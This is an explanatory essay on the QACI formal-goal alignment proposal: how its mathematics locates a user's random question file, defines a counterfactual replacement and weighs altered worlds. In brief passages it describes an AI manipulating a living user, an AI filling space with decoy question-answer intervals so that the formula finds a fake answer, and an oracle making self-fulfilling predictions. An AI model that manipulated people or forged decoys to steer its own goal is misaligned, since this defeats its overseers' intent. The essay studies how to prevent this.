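# How the QACI formal goal defines what a user would have answered to a different question

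## The question QACI puts to a past user

QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) is a proposal for a goal, written entirely in mathematics, that a very capable AI could pursue with good results. Tamsin Leake, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people want), published the idea in 2022. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had written about how hard it is to put human values into a formula. Leake's formula picks out one person during one stretch of time and uses, in place of a list of values, what that person would have written if a file of random data on their computer had instead held a question. The file never held a question, so the formula has to define exactly what "would have written" means.

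In Leake's story, a user named Cindy runs a program that turns noise from her webcam and other sources into one gigabyte of random data. The program saves the data on her computer and shows it to her as text. Leake calls this file the question, though Cindy sees only gibberish. Cindy then writes a second file, the answer. She has a day to do this in the 2022 version and about a week in a later one. The AI starts only after the answer exists.

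The AI's goal is to maximize whatever utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) the answer file would have specified if the question file had contained the words "what should the utility function be?" followed by enough spaces to fill one gigabyte. The spaces are needed because the definition replaces one string of bits with another of equal length. The plan relies on the fact that Cindy knows all of it beforehand. If she opened the file and found English, she would recognize the situation and start working on an answer. Her actual reply to the gibberish contains no instructions for the AI.

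The AI uses the random file to locate Cindy. The file distinguishes her computer, and so her, from everything else in every world the AI considers possible. A gigabyte is eight billion bits, so a second random file of that size would match it with a probability of one in 2 to the power of eight billion. Some readers objected that one exchange about random data reveals almost nothing about a brain. The exchange would indeed be useless as training data, but once the AI has found Cindy, it can learn how she thinks by other means, such as asking her or scanning her brain.

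Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* uses characters from the anime series to explain why the interval between question and answer lies before the AI's launch. An AI that puts questions to a living user can manipulate the user, or the channel between them, until it gets whichever answer makes its job easiest. It cannot manipulate a week that is already over, and it does not choose the question, whose wording its designers fix in advance. One character objects that a goal tied to a past person locks in that person's values. The reply is that a reasonable person, asked in earnest, would ask for a world in which people can go on reflecting and changing their minds, rather than demand that everyone watch the most popular television show of 2023. Locking in such a world seems acceptable. This defence depends on the choice of user, because the timing protects Cindy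 from manipulation by the AI but does not make her wise.

### Worlds, blobs and simplicity

Leake and Julia Persson, a colleague at the research organization Orthogonal, wrote out the full definition in 2023 in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. The definition uses a few concepts, and a toy universe from Leake's dialogue helps explain most of them. That universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells, each alive or dead, that a fixed rule updates step by step.

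A *world hypothesis*, written α, is an initial state and the rules for computing a universe forward from it. In the Game of Life, a starting pattern and the update rule form one world hypothesis. For Cindy, the relevant hypothesis would be some description of the early universe and its physics.

A *world-state*, written ω, is a complete description of a universe at one moment. In the toy universe, it is the list of every live cell at one tick. If the universe is quantum and splits into branches, a world-state describes one branch. Each hypothesis spreads a total weight of one over the world-states it leads to. Leake and Persson make the weight of a time step shrink with the square of its number, so the thousandth step gets a millionth of the weight of the first. If they had halved the weight at every step instead, the thousandth step would get less than one part in 10^300 of the first step's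 weight, and a world as old as Cindy's would get almost no weight.

A *blob* is a bitstring of fixed length stored somewhere in a world. If live cells count as ones, eight neighbouring cells that alternate between alive and dead store the blob 10101010. Cindy's question is a blob of eight billion bits stored in her computer's hardware.

The *simplicity prior* is a weighting that gives more mass to objects that short programs can produce. A file of a million zeros gets a high weight, since a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin flips gets a tiny one, since a program that prints it must, in all likelihood, contain about a million bits. Leake and Persson suggest a way to fix the numbers. Take every program i and run it on a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Whenever the machine's tape shows the object x after n steps, add

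1 / (2^|i| · (n + 1))²

to the weight of x, where |i| is the length of the program in bits. Then rescale so that all the weights sum to one. One extra bit of program divides a contribution by four, and so does a doubling of n + 1, which is roughly the running time. Repeated information costs almost nothing: a pair of identical long files weighs hardly less than one of them alone, because a short instruction makes the copy.

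The question has to be random because of this weighting. A program that takes in a complete description of Cindy's world and returns her file might contain the whole gigabyte and print it whatever the world looks like. It might instead contain instructions for reading a certain stretch of memory in a certain computer. Random data has no short description, so the first kind of program is about a gigabyte long. The second kind can be far shorter, and then it gets vastly more weight. If the file held only zeros, a trivial program could print it without reading the world, and the file would be useless as a coordinate.

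### A goal that nobody can calculate

No machine could evaluate this goal exactly, because the formula runs every world hypothesis from its beginning. Leake and Persson also admit only programs that halt on every input, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no algorithm can reliably identify those programs. The exact value may therefore be impossible to compute even with unlimited time and memory.

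Leake replies that people already make sensible guesses about such quantities. One example considers all the worlds that run forward from a simple beginning and arrive at the room where the dialogue's three characters are talking, and asks whether the boy Shinji is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. Calculating the answer would require computing the history of the universe up to that room, but anyone who knows Shinji can guess it. An AI could do at least as well, if only because it could consult people. In Leake's account, the formula has one definite value whether or not anyone can work it out, and the AI is uncertain about what that value is.

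*The formal goal is a pointer* (2024), a short essay on the same complaint, goes further. It argues that an AI that keeps improving itself will come to understand human values anyway, so the formula only has to single those values out, even if the process it describes is intractable. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on decision theory, asked what would keep such an AI from making a catastrophic mistake while it is confident enough to act but does not yet understand the goal well. The essay's author suggested adapting a rule against doing harm but had not worked out a version. The essay also concedes that if the formula singles out something other than human values, a capable AI will notice that just as easily and pursue the other thing. Better guessing would not fix a wrong definition, so Leake treats the two problems separately. One can assume an AI that guesses well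 and still ask whether the mathematics picks out the right person and the right reply.

### From PreDCA to the 2023 formalization

Leake started from PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a proposal by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. Under PreDCA, the AI first works out where it is among all possible worlds. It then looks for its precursor, the agent with the most causal influence on its creation, and applies tests meant to ensure that this agent is the human user. Finally, it infers the precursor's utility function and maximizes it.

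Leake took from this the idea of describing the world from outside, as a single large computation containing the AI, and the idea of serving the user as they were before the AI existed. Leake doubted the step that identifies an agent mathematically and infers its values. That step might pick out the wrong part of the user's mind, a nearby fly, or the process of evolution. A bitstring is a simpler target than an agent, and information theory gives some guarantees about how hard it is to find one by chance.

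The 2022 post presented the idea as a way to build goals by making the AI's goal depend on the answer a user would have given to a different question. For the counterfactual itself, Leake pointed to existing theory, possibly Kosoy's. A later narrative explanation introduced Cindy and gave the goal in nearly the form described above, but still used "replaced" without defining it. Leake took up that gap in a post on blob location, asking how mathematics could refer to a piece of data in a physical world and to the same world with other data in its place.

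In 2023 Orthogonal announced itself as a non-profit based in Europe, with QACI as its foremost agenda. On May 5 of that year Leake, writing as carado (2023), called QACI the organization's best candidate for a formal goal in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*. Leake later formalized QACI with Persson, and they warn that Cindy's story is no longer quite up to date. In their version the AI takes a single action and halts, and the user's answer supplies a scoring of possible actions instead of the utility function Cindy was to supply. The replacement text is therefore a request for a good scoring of actions, but the central counterfactual is unchanged.

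A decade earlier, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had tried to define a goal through a person's response to an input they never received. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, took the term "indirect normativity" from Bostrom. *Indirect normativity*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as specifying an AI's values through, for example, what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Nobody has been in such conditions, which might include deliberating for far longer than a human life, so a formal version has to define what a real person would say in them. Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, his was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats, though he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling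 AI. QACI takes the same general approach, and its particular contribution is the file, a physical object that the user handles and whose every bit can be stated in the formula.

### What a definition has to do

Leake wrote in the post on blob location that the mathematics must locate the blobs, put them in causal order, and insert replacements.

QACI has to locate the question, the answer and the AI. Each location includes a place, a time and an encoding, meaning how the particles of a hard drive or memory chip represent ones and zeros. Leake did not expect a single certain result and proposed a set of weighted hypotheses, such as a 40 per cent chance that the blob is in one location and a 25 per cent chance that it is in another. Some will be wrong. Leake calls a mislocation naive when a hypothesis fails to capture the intended file, so that a replacement produces garbage. Leake hopes that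 such errors behave like noise and that the correct hypotheses outweigh them. In an adversarial mislocation, which is worse, some agent, perhaps a distant alien civilization or the AI itself, arranges matter so that the formula finds a decoy and takes its answer from there. Later, carado called a closely related danger, malignancy in the prior, a strong crux in the design of goals.

Checking causal order guards against decoys that the AI might build. After its launch, the AI could fill nearly all the space within its reach with fake intervals, each easier to locate than Cindy's. Leake therefore wanted to keep only triples of locations in which the question precedes the answer and the answer precedes the first instance of the AI. For any two location hypotheses, the mathematics should determine whether one location precedes the other, as a yes or no or as a degree of confidence. Combinations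 in the wrong order should lose weight or be excluded.

The 2023 version meets this demand only indirectly. Leake and Persson add two further blobs, which they call observations, rather than locating the running AI. They fill these with material that identifies our world, such as a copy of Wikipedia and the AI's own code. The user's side produces one observation before the question and the other between the question and the launch. The formula looks for the question in the future of the earlier observation. It then requires the later observation's world-state to be more in the future of the question's world-state than the reverse. A character in Leake's dialogue calls this condition "a bit hacky". These conditions place the question between the two observations, but the formula needs other means to ensure that the answer comes before the launch.

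Each location hypothesis must also include a way to replace the blob with other bits. The result must be a whole world-state from which the same physics can run forward until someone writes an answer. Replacing the blob is harder than reading it, because a program can read Cindy's file without error and still not specify what else in her room, if anything, should change when the file does.

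## Replacing one bitstring in a described world

Leake and Persson use a single function, Loc, both to find a blob and to define its replacement. Loc takes a world hypothesis α, the blob b, a distribution δ that weights the world-states to search, and background information ξ. It returns weighted blob locations. Each location has its own counterfactual insertion function γ, which accepts any bitstring of the same length as b and returns a complete world-state with that bitstring in b's place.

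### Taking a world-state apart

The characters in Leake's dialogue build Loc in stages. Their first version can find a blob in a world-state but can't replace it. It uses every program that takes in a whole world-state and returns b, weighted by simplicity. In the Game of Life, such a program might return the states of eight particular cells.

The next version uses a pair of programs. The first program, f, splits a world-state ω into the blob and the remainder τ (tau), which stands for everything else:

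f(ω) = (b, τ)

The second program, g, takes a blob and a remainder and builds a world-state from them. If τ stays fixed and only the blob varies, g becomes the insertion function:

γ(b″) = g(b″, τ)

In the toy universe, f might copy out eight cells and keep the list of the other live cells as τ. Then g would put eight new values in place of the original eight.

For the factual blob, one can check g's output against the factual world-state. For any other blob there is no such world-state to compare it with, so the definition relies on f again. When f examines the altered world-state, it must return the inserted blob and the same remainder:

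f(γ(b″)) = (b″, τ) for every b″ of the same length as b

This *round-trip condition* excludes a g that ignores its input and always rebuilds the factual world. It also excludes a g that writes the new blob where f does not read it. One character asks whether the condition is circular. Another concedes that many choices of f and g satisfy it, perhaps too many.

The lengths must match because f always returns the same number of bits, and a longer text would not fit in the space the old file occupied. Leake and Persson say it would otherwise make little sense to speak of replacing bits. The lengths must also match because Loc averages over all possible replacement blobs, and Leake and Persson define a uniform distribution so that it gives zero weight to everything in an infinite set. If blobs could have any length, every location would have a weight of zero.

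An earlier post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, contained a looser form of the same idea. A "carver" split a world into a piece of data and "everything else". The carver also supplied two functions, one to extract data in the same way from other worlds and one to put different data back. The AI received both the question and the answer that the user actually wrote, and the scheme carved out each of them. It measured the simplicity of the resulting four functions together and ignored the simplicity of the rest of the world. The post noted that the extraction functions would return garbage from most other worlds, which might drown out the correct results, and that the carver might pick out a user in the future.

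The 2023 version no longer needs the user's real answer, because it searches for a new one in the future of the altered world. It also weighs each location by time, the amount of computation and shared history. The sketch already limited the length of the text given to the counterfactual user, which excluded the original question because any text containing it would be too long.

### The weight of a location

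To find the weight of an insertion function γ, Loc adds up the following product over every combination of programs, world-states and replacement blobs that yields γ:

K(f, g | ξ) · δ(ω) · (1/2ⁿ) · SimilarPasts(ω, g(b′, τ)) / (R_g + R_f)

Here n is the length of the blob in bits and b′ is a replacement blob.

The factor K(f, g | ξ) is the weight that the simplicity prior gives to the two programs as a pair, given ξ. Both programs must encode where Cindy's computer is and how its hardware represents ones and zeros. Because Loc weighs them together, that information counts only once. ξ lets separate uses of Loc share information too. The full goal has to locate four blobs: the two observations, the question and the answer. ξ might describe how to read the memory of one particular laptop, so that each use of Loc adds only a date and a memory range. If that description takes a thousand bits,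 the formula counts a thousand bits instead of four thousand.

ξ has a simplicity weight of its own. Leake rejects the idea of letting it share information with the observations, because f could then return an observation as a constant without finding it in the world.

The next factor, δ(ω), is the weight of the world-state in which f finds the blob. For Cindy's question, δ covers the future of the world-state that contains the earlier observation, and the weight is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the number of steps since then. For each pair of programs, Loc is meant to keep only the matching world-states with the highest weight. In a universe without branches, that means the first moment at which f finds the file. In a quantum universe, a world-state on a heavier branch can have more weight than a slightly earlier one on a lighter branch.

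Leake and Persson describe a comparison among all the world-states in which f and g work, but τ is one of the variables in the formula's outer sum, so the formula, read literally, makes a separate comparison for every remainder. If f keeps a full record of the rest of the world, only one world-state goes with each remainder, and it is compared with no others. Every moment at which the file exists then counts, not just the first. To match the description, the formula should compare all world-states for which f returns b, and then take τ from the winner.

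The dialogue also mistakenly drops the condition f(ω) = (b, τ) as redundant, because the search for the highest weight already includes it. But if no world-state matches, they all tie at zero and the search returns every one of them, so a blob that appears nowhere could still get some weight. Restoring the condition fixes this.

The fraction 1/2ⁿ turns the sum over replacement blobs into an average. For each replacement, R_g is the number of steps g takes to build the altered world-state, and R_f is the number f takes to read it. The simplicity prior uses a different running time, the time a universal machine needs to print the text of f and g. Doubling R_g + R_f halves the weight of a location, so slow programs lose much less weight than long ones. The remaining factor, SimilarPasts, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much past the factual and altered world-states share.

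The remainder τ has no factor of its own. It contains Cindy, her room and the rest of the universe, and f computes it from the world-state. If the simplicity prior applied to τ, the heaviest locations would be in worlds that contained little besides the file, with no Cindy to read it. A side effect of leaving τ out is that a very short g can do something elaborate by following instructions stored in τ, since the prior weighs only the text of g.

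The weights that Loc returns usually add up to much less than one. Their total measures how easily Loc can find the blob in δ, and the full formula multiplies by this total. A world hypothesis in which Cindy's file is hard to find therefore has little influence on the goal, whatever she would have answered.

### Six ways to read two bits

A two-bit blob is enough to show what the round-trip condition leaves open. Suppose the factual blob is 10. The plain version of f copies the two bits from the computer's memory, and its partner g writes two new bits in the same place. A second version of f reads the same bits but swaps the values 01 and 11 before returning the result. Its g makes the same swap before writing.

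Both versions of f return 10 for the factual world, because the exchange does not affect 10. Both pairs also pass the round-trip test. If the replacement is 01, the second g writes 11. The second f then reads 11, exchanges it, and returns 01, as the condition requires. But the computer now contains 11, so if 01 was the question meant for Cindy, she has received a different one.

Four bitstrings can be matched with four stored patterns in 24 ways. Six of these keep 10 matched with its own pattern, because the other three strings can be matched in any order. The factual blob rules out the other eighteen. For example, a program that inverts every bit would return 01 and fail to find the file. With n bits, only one in 2ⁿ of the possible matchings keeps the factual blob in place. A gigabyte of random data is therefore an excellent test for errors that affect every file alike, such as confusion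 about which electric charge stands for a one, but it can't detect errors that affect only other files, including the request to Cindy.

SimilarPasts cannot separate the six either, because it enters the formula as an average over all replacement blobs. Both versions of g produce the same four world-states under different labels, so if their running times are equal, their averages are equal. Only the simplicity prior can give the plain reading much more weight.

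The gap between the two weights depends on how many extra bits of program the exchange takes. Under the definition Leake and Persson suggest, each extra bit divides the weight by four. If the shortest description of the second pair is ten bits longer than that of the first and takes about as long to print, then the first pair, which is the plain reading, has about 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) times the weight. That factor would offset a millionfold increase in R_g + R_f.

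There may be many distorted readings, so their total weight matters too. If each consists of the plain program plus k extra bits, there are at most 2ᵏ of them for each k, each with about 1/4ᵏ of the plain program's weight, so together they have at most about 1/2ᵏ of it. For all k from ten upwards, the total is at most about 1/512, which seems tolerable. If distortions can take as few as two extra bits, the bound rises to one half.

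A short program could be enough to distort Cindy's file. Suppose that her random data begins with a 1. English text in ASCII, the standard code for plain text, always begins with a 0. A program could leave every file that begins with 1 alone and, in every other file, invert all the bits after the first. This rule leaves the factual file intact, passes the round-trip test, and turns the request into gibberish. The program doesn't need to include any of Cindy's data beyond the first bit. Its length depends on the universal machine behind the prior, and the two-bit example works as intended only if the plain reading is shorter on that machine. The rough sketch had already warned that details of how Turing machines are encoded could dominate its results.

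### Copies of the file

Cindy's random data passes through memory, disk and screen, so "replace the file" could mean changing any one of these copies or all of them. A second toy example shows how f and g can differ on this point. Its whole world-state is two bits on a disk and two in memory, with 10 in both places. Each version of f in the table reads the blob from the disk, and the replacement blob is 01.

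| What f keeps as the remainder | Value of τ | What g produces |
|---|---|---|
| The bits in memory | 10 | Disk 01, memory 10 |
| A record of where disk and memory differ | 00 | Disk 01, memory 01 |
| Nothing | empty | Disk 01, memory 00 |

All three pairs pass the round-trip test for every two-bit blob. The first changes only the disk. The second records that disk and memory agree, so its g has to change both. That seems right for a copy, but the same method would also work if the last two bits described the lamps in Cindy's room, and a new question would then switch her lamps. The condition f(γ(b″)) = (b″, τ) does not distinguish these cases, because "everything except the blob" means whatever f returns as the remainder.

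In the third pair, f discards the memory and g always fills it with zeros, so g does not return the factual world even when given the factual blob 10. Leake and Persson say that inserting the factual blob gives back the factual world-state, and an early version in the dialogue did require g(b, τ) = ω. The round-trip condition replaced that requirement but does not imply it when f discards information. Either SimilarPasts must give such a pair a low weight, or the definition should require both conditions.

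For a real computer, g does not have to find and alter every copy if it acts early enough. Suppose the program assembles the whole gigabyte in memory before doing anything else with it. At that moment there is only one complete copy. If g changes it and the world then runs forward, the computer saves the new text to disk and displays it. Leake introduced the choice of the earliest matching state mainly to keep out files that an adversary might create later, but it also reduces the number of copies g has to change.

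Choosing the earliest moment does not settle which copy f should read, because Loc makes that choice separately for each pair of programs. A pair that reads memory gets the moment when the data is complete in memory, and a pair that reads the disk gets the later moment when the data is complete on disk. If Cindy's screen takes its text from memory, changing only the disk copy at that later moment leaves her looking at gibberish.

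The time distribution gives the earlier location almost no advantage. If the earlier observation was complete a day before the question, and each second takes the same number of computing steps, a location one second later loses only about 0.002 per cent of its weight. Differences in the length and speed of the programs matter far more, and they could favour the disk. For instance, if the observations are on the same disk, a description of its format in ξ helps to find all of them.

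Cindy's program could avoid much of this difficulty by assembling the data in memory, saving it to disk, erasing the copy in memory, and then reading the file back from the disk before showing it to her. A replacement in memory would carry over to the disk, and a replacement on the disk would carry over to the screen, so she would see the right question in either case. The program would have to finish assembling the data before saving any of it. If it saved the first half while still generating the second, the first half would already be on disk when memory first held a complete copy, and replacing that copy would not change it. The program doesn't need to handle replacements on the screen, because the screen cannot show a gigabyte of text at once and so no single world-state has the whole file there.

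### When Loc finds the wrong thing by accident

An accidental mislocation can also occur far from Cindy's computer. Leake mentions "boltzmann blobs", copies of the file that arise by chance somewhere in a universe. They should carry very little weight, because chance matches are so rare that stating where to find one would take about eight billion bits. A program with such an address is as long as one that contains the file itself.

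Errors at the right computer are more worrying, since their programs can be almost as short as the correct ones. Leake's hope that accidental errors will behave like noise is most plausible if the errors are unrelated. But a program that changes the wrong copy makes the same mistake for every question, and there is no general reason for it to have less weight than a program that changes the right one.

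Such a location can keep its full weight even though Cindy sees gibberish and writes her ordinary reply, which contains no scoring of actions. For each question location, Leake and Persson rescale the weights of the resulting scoring functions to add up to one. This keeps a good location from losing influence because its answer is hard to find, but it applies to bad locations too. If Loc can interpret any data in that world as a valid answer, however little weight it gives that interpretation, the scoring functions from that data share the location's entire weight. Since the simplicity prior gives some weight to every program, few locations are likely to yield no scoring functions at all. The stray scoring functions might favour different actions and cancel out, but short ones would probably dominate, and those could well agree with one another.

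## Which altered world counts as the right one

Many altered worlds contain the right question and pass the round-trip condition, which requires f to read back whatever g wrote. In one, the webcam noise came out differently. In another, gibberish turns into English while Cindy is looking at it. *Why are counterfactuals elusive?* describes a similar case, in which someone swaps a cube of the atmosphere for one with a rain cloud in it. People see the cloud appear out of nowhere and are frightened, which isn't part of what anyone meant to suppose. Leake and Persson try to favour worlds like the first by measuring how much past each altered world shares with the factual one.

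### How much past two worlds share

Write F(x, y) for the weight that the physics of a world hypothesis α gives to the world-state y as a future of x. For a factual world-state ω and an altered one ω′,

SimilarPasts(ω, ω′) = Σ F(α, ω₁) · F(ω₁, ω) · F(ω₁, ω′)

The sum runs over every world-state ω₁. Each term multiplies three weights: the weight of ω₁ in the universe, the weight with which it leads to the factual state, and the weight with which it leads to the altered state. An earlier state therefore adds to the sum only if it can lead to both. When a reader of Leake and Persson asked whether this was a dot product, Leake replied that it was something like one.

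Suppose a computer measures two fair quantum bits and saves the results to a file, and let m be the weight of the world-state just before the measurement. Each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4. If the factual file is 10 and the replacement is 01, the earlier state contributes m · 1/4 · 1/4, or m/16. It contributes the same amount for every other pair of outcomes, so this shared past gives no replacement more weight than another.

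Now suppose the computer has just copied the bits from memory to disk, and g changes only the disk. The altered state has 10 in memory and 01 on the disk. Only histories in which a copying fault flipped both bits lead to that state. If such faults happen once in a trillion copies, the score drops to a few trillionths of what it was. This is how SimilarPasts is supposed to penalize an edit to the wrong copy.

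### Later is not the same as descended from

The formula works this way only if F(ω₁, ω) measures how readily ω₁ turns into ω. The definition that Leake and Persson sketch doesn't measure this. They let s(n, ω) be the weight of ω after n steps from the beginning α, and they build F(ω₁, ω) from products s(n₁, ω₁) · s(n₁ + n₂, ω). They describe this as finding paths from α to ω₁ and then longer paths from α to ω, but the longer paths need not pass through ω₁.

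A small universe with two coin tosses shows the difference. The first toss decides whether Cindy or Bob becomes the user, and the second decides whether the file is 0 or 1. In the factual world, Cindy is the user and the file is 0. Replacing the 0 with a 1 gives two candidate worlds, one where Cindy has the 1 and one where Bob has it.

If F measures descent and one ignores the weights for elapsed time, both candidates get 1/16 from the state before the first toss. The state in which Cindy has become the user adds 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2, or 1/8, to her candidate and nothing to Bob's, so Cindy's altered world wins by 3/16 to 1/16. Under the sketch as written, the two candidates tie, because the state in which Bob is the user comes before both and so counts as part of the past of Cindy's world too.

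The repair is to start the second stretch of computation at ω₁ instead of α. The search for Cindy's answer uses the same function, so it needs the same repair. The rest of this section assumes the repair has been made.

### What the average hides

A single location has to work for any question, because the altered Cindy may ask questions of further altered Cindys. Loc therefore averages SimilarPasts over all possible replacement blobs. The round-trip condition must hold for every blob, but similarity only has to be high on average, so it can be low for some blobs.

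If we consider only the past before the measurement in the two-bit example, a location that works for three replacements but wrecks the world for the fourth keeps three quarters of its score. With an n-bit file, a location that fails on one replacement loses about one part in 2ⁿ of its score. For a gigabyte file, this loss is negligible, even if the failed replacement is the request to Cindy.

A short rule can single out that request, because it is a short text followed by a very long run of zeros. A program could contain the rule "if the last thousand bits are all zero, also swap these two regions of memory", and the swap might crash her computer. The partner program f would undo the swap on reading, so the pair would pass the round-trip test. The rule affects one blob in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so it barely changes the result of SimilarPasts. The simplicity prior does penalize the rule, since each extra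 bit of program divides the weight by four. If the rule adds thirty bits, the location has about a billion-billionth of the weight of one without the rule.

A larger gap arises because the factual blob is itself one of the replacements in the average. When g puts the real file back, it returns the factual world, so the entire past is shared up to the present. Any other replacement gives a world that shares only the past before the random bits came out.

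In the two-bit case, the factual state has a weight of 1/4 and leads to itself with certainty, so it contributes 1/4 to its own score. The state before the measurement contributes 1/16 for each of the four replacements, or 1/4 in total. The two totals are equal for a file of any length.

The weights for elapsed time then upset this balance. F falls with the square of the number of steps, and SimilarPasts multiplies two such factors, so an ancestor k steps back has a weight proportional to 1/(k + 1)⁴. The present moment (k = 0) has a weight of 1, and all earlier moments together have a weight of about 0.08.

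Comparing the factual file with itself supplies more than 92 per cent of the score of even a perfect location. Replacing the file with itself does no harm, so a location that changes only the disk copy keeps that 92 per cent. Its score therefore falls by less than a tenth, when the penalty should have reduced it by a factor of about a trillion.

It would help if Loc left the factual blob out of the average and if each query applied SimilarPasts to the question it actually inserts. Without these changes, Leake's hope that correct locations will outweigh the noise depends almost entirely on the simplicity prior.

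### Interventions, small miracles and backtracking

Philosophers and statisticians have argued for decades about what to hold fixed in a counterfactual. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) describes two options for a deterministic world, where the laws and the starting conditions settle everything that happens. For anything to have gone differently, either something broke the laws or the starting conditions were different.

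Their worked example has three quantities, and Cindy's case can supply the meanings. Let X be the light in her room, which she sees and which the webcam also turns into part of the file. Let Y be the file and Z her reply. Each also depends on a background term of its own:

X = U_X, Y = X + U_Y, Z = X + Y + U_Z

Suppose the factual values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. The background terms must then be 1, 1 and −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3?

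Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, answers with an *intervention*, which deletes the equation for Y, sets Y to 3, and leaves the background terms and the other equations unchanged. The light stays at 1 and Z becomes 3. In Cindy's case, the file changes and everything that led up to it stays the same.

A *backtracking* counterfactual keeps all three equations and lets the background terms change. If U_Y rises to 2, Z is again 3. If the light rises to 2 instead, Z is 4, because Cindy's reply also depends on the light. If each accounts for half the change, Z is 3.5. Von Kügelgen and colleagues choose among these answers by adding a probability distribution over altered backgrounds, given the real one. If the light and U_Y have equal spreads, the even split is the most likely.

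The philosopher David Lewis allows the altered world to break the laws of nature, but as little as possible. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), he ranks possible worlds by their similarity to ours. Avoiding large, widespread violations of law matters most, followed by matching the facts of our world perfectly over as much of space and time as possible, and then by avoiding small, local violations. For Cindy, the closest world would match ours until just before the file was created. A small violation of law, which Lewis calls a miracle, would then change the bits, and the ordinary laws would hold afterwards. Pearl found these miracles elusive and preferred his "principled minisurgeries", though von Kügelgen and colleagues note that he considered the two accounts essentially equivalent.

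QACI combines these approaches. The program g writes new bits whatever their causes were, as an intervention does. SimilarPasts then checks whether the same beginning and the same physics could have led to the result, as a backtracker would. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that a measure of closeness between worlds should be symmetric, as SimilarPasts is, and that no world should be closer to the factual one than the factual world itself. The unrepaired sketch violates the second condition. If the factual outcome had a 10 per cent chance and the alternative 90 per cent, the alternative would score nine times as high as the factual state scores against itself.

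Requiring a plausible history has a drawback. In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Elga argued that Lewis's analysis goes wrong in many ordinary cases involving irreversible processes, such as frying an egg. If we start with the room as it is after the egg has fried, move a few particles, and run the physical laws backwards, the egg almost never unfries, because unfrying depended on every particle being exactly where it was.

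The same holds for a computer that has just stored a file. If g changes the stored bits but leaves the warm air the computer gave off while storing the old ones, hardly any history from a simple beginning leads to that state. Yet the world would behave normally from then on, so Cindy would notice nothing wrong and would read the question.

A strict test of shared past would therefore penalize harmless edits as well as harmful ones. To pass it, g might have to recompute everything from the moment before the noise, which requires a program that contains the laws of physics. Removing the factual blob from the average would expose the wrong-copy edits, but also the plain bit-editor. A better measure would ignore differences that cannot affect what Cindy reads and writes, but nobody has defined one for QACI.

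*Which counterfactuals should an AI follow* adds ordinary conditioning to the list of candidates, which means assuming the supposition is true and working out what else is probably true. If Cindy's gigabyte turned out to hold an English sentence followed by padding, somebody probably typed it, because even a one-in-a-million prank is far more likely than noise that spells out a request by luck. SimilarPasts also multiplies by how likely each history is, so for this one question it would give more weight to the prankster's world. That world would be a poor one to consult, since Cindy might spend her week looking for the intruder. The average over all blobs prevents this in most cases, because a random-looking replacement gives no reason to suspect a prank.

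### Random files and deterministic programs

Leake has suggested that a question generated by quantum randomness might not need to be edited. If the universe splits into branches whenever a quantum event has several outcomes, then every possible file appears in some branch. Inserting a question could mean finding the branch where the randomly generated file is that question. Such a branch breaks no physical law and contains no mismatched copies, but a universe that contains every possible file could also contain forgeries.

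This works only if every bit of the file is random. Suppose Cindy's program took 256 random bits from the webcam and stretched them into a gigabyte with a fixed formula. It could then produce at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2 to the power of eight billion possible files, and the request would almost certainly not be one of them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that a backtracking counterfactual has no solution when the laws exclude the supposition. For example, if the laws make Y always equal X, no change to the background conditions can make them differ.

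The AI's own code, like any program that runs correctly on a fixed input, gives the same output in every branch. Supposing that it gave a different output means supposing that a mathematical fact is false, which is called a *logical counterfactual*.

Decision theorists need these suppositions. Under Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory, an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of the mathematical function it computes. If two computers in separate rooms run the same program, intervening on one does not change the other's output. An agent following functional decision theory supposes that both outputs change together. Yudkowsky and Soares had no general method for working out what else would change if the function had a different output.

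Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*, a study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, shows how a naive method of comparing choices can fail. An agent that knows its own code can take either five dollars or ten, and it looks for proofs of what follows from each choice. If it takes the five, "I take the ten" is false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies anything, including "I take the ten and get nothing". An agent that finds a proof that taking the ten leads to getting nothing will take the five, and that choice makes the proven implication true because its premise is now false.

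QACI's central step avoids this problem because Cindy's file is a physical object that could have been different. The AI's uncertainty about its goal also avoids it. A person can give each digit a 10 per cent chance of being the millionth digit of pi without supposing that pi has a different value.

The problem returns in judging how good an action would be. Under the formula, the altered Cindy must score every action the AI could take, and for all but one of them she must consider what would follow if a deterministic program returned something it does not return. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* proposed leaving that to her, the past user, who could pick the decision theory and deal with the AI's place in the world.

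Leake's dialogue mentions that Loc could also find the AI's action in the world and replace it, the same way it replaces the question. But this would change only one output on one computer. If other computers ran the same program, they would keep the old output, which would make this the wrong supposition under functional decision theory.

### Making the question really possible

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, avoided strange suppositions in a related design, the counterfactual oracle. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. If people read its prediction and act on it, the oracle can learn to make self-fulfilling predictions. In Armstrong's design, a random event occasionally erases the answer before anyone reads it. The system rewards the oracle only in those cases, by comparing its prediction with what happened. The oracle therefore predicts what will happen if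 nobody sees its answer. That supposition is well defined because it sometimes comes true, through a random event that the oracle cannot influence.

Cindy's program could use the same idea. It could have a 1 per cent chance of showing her the real request instead of random data. Otherwise, the file would be random and QACI would use it as before. The altered world could then arise from an ordinary chance event, rather than from eight billion random bits happening to match the request.

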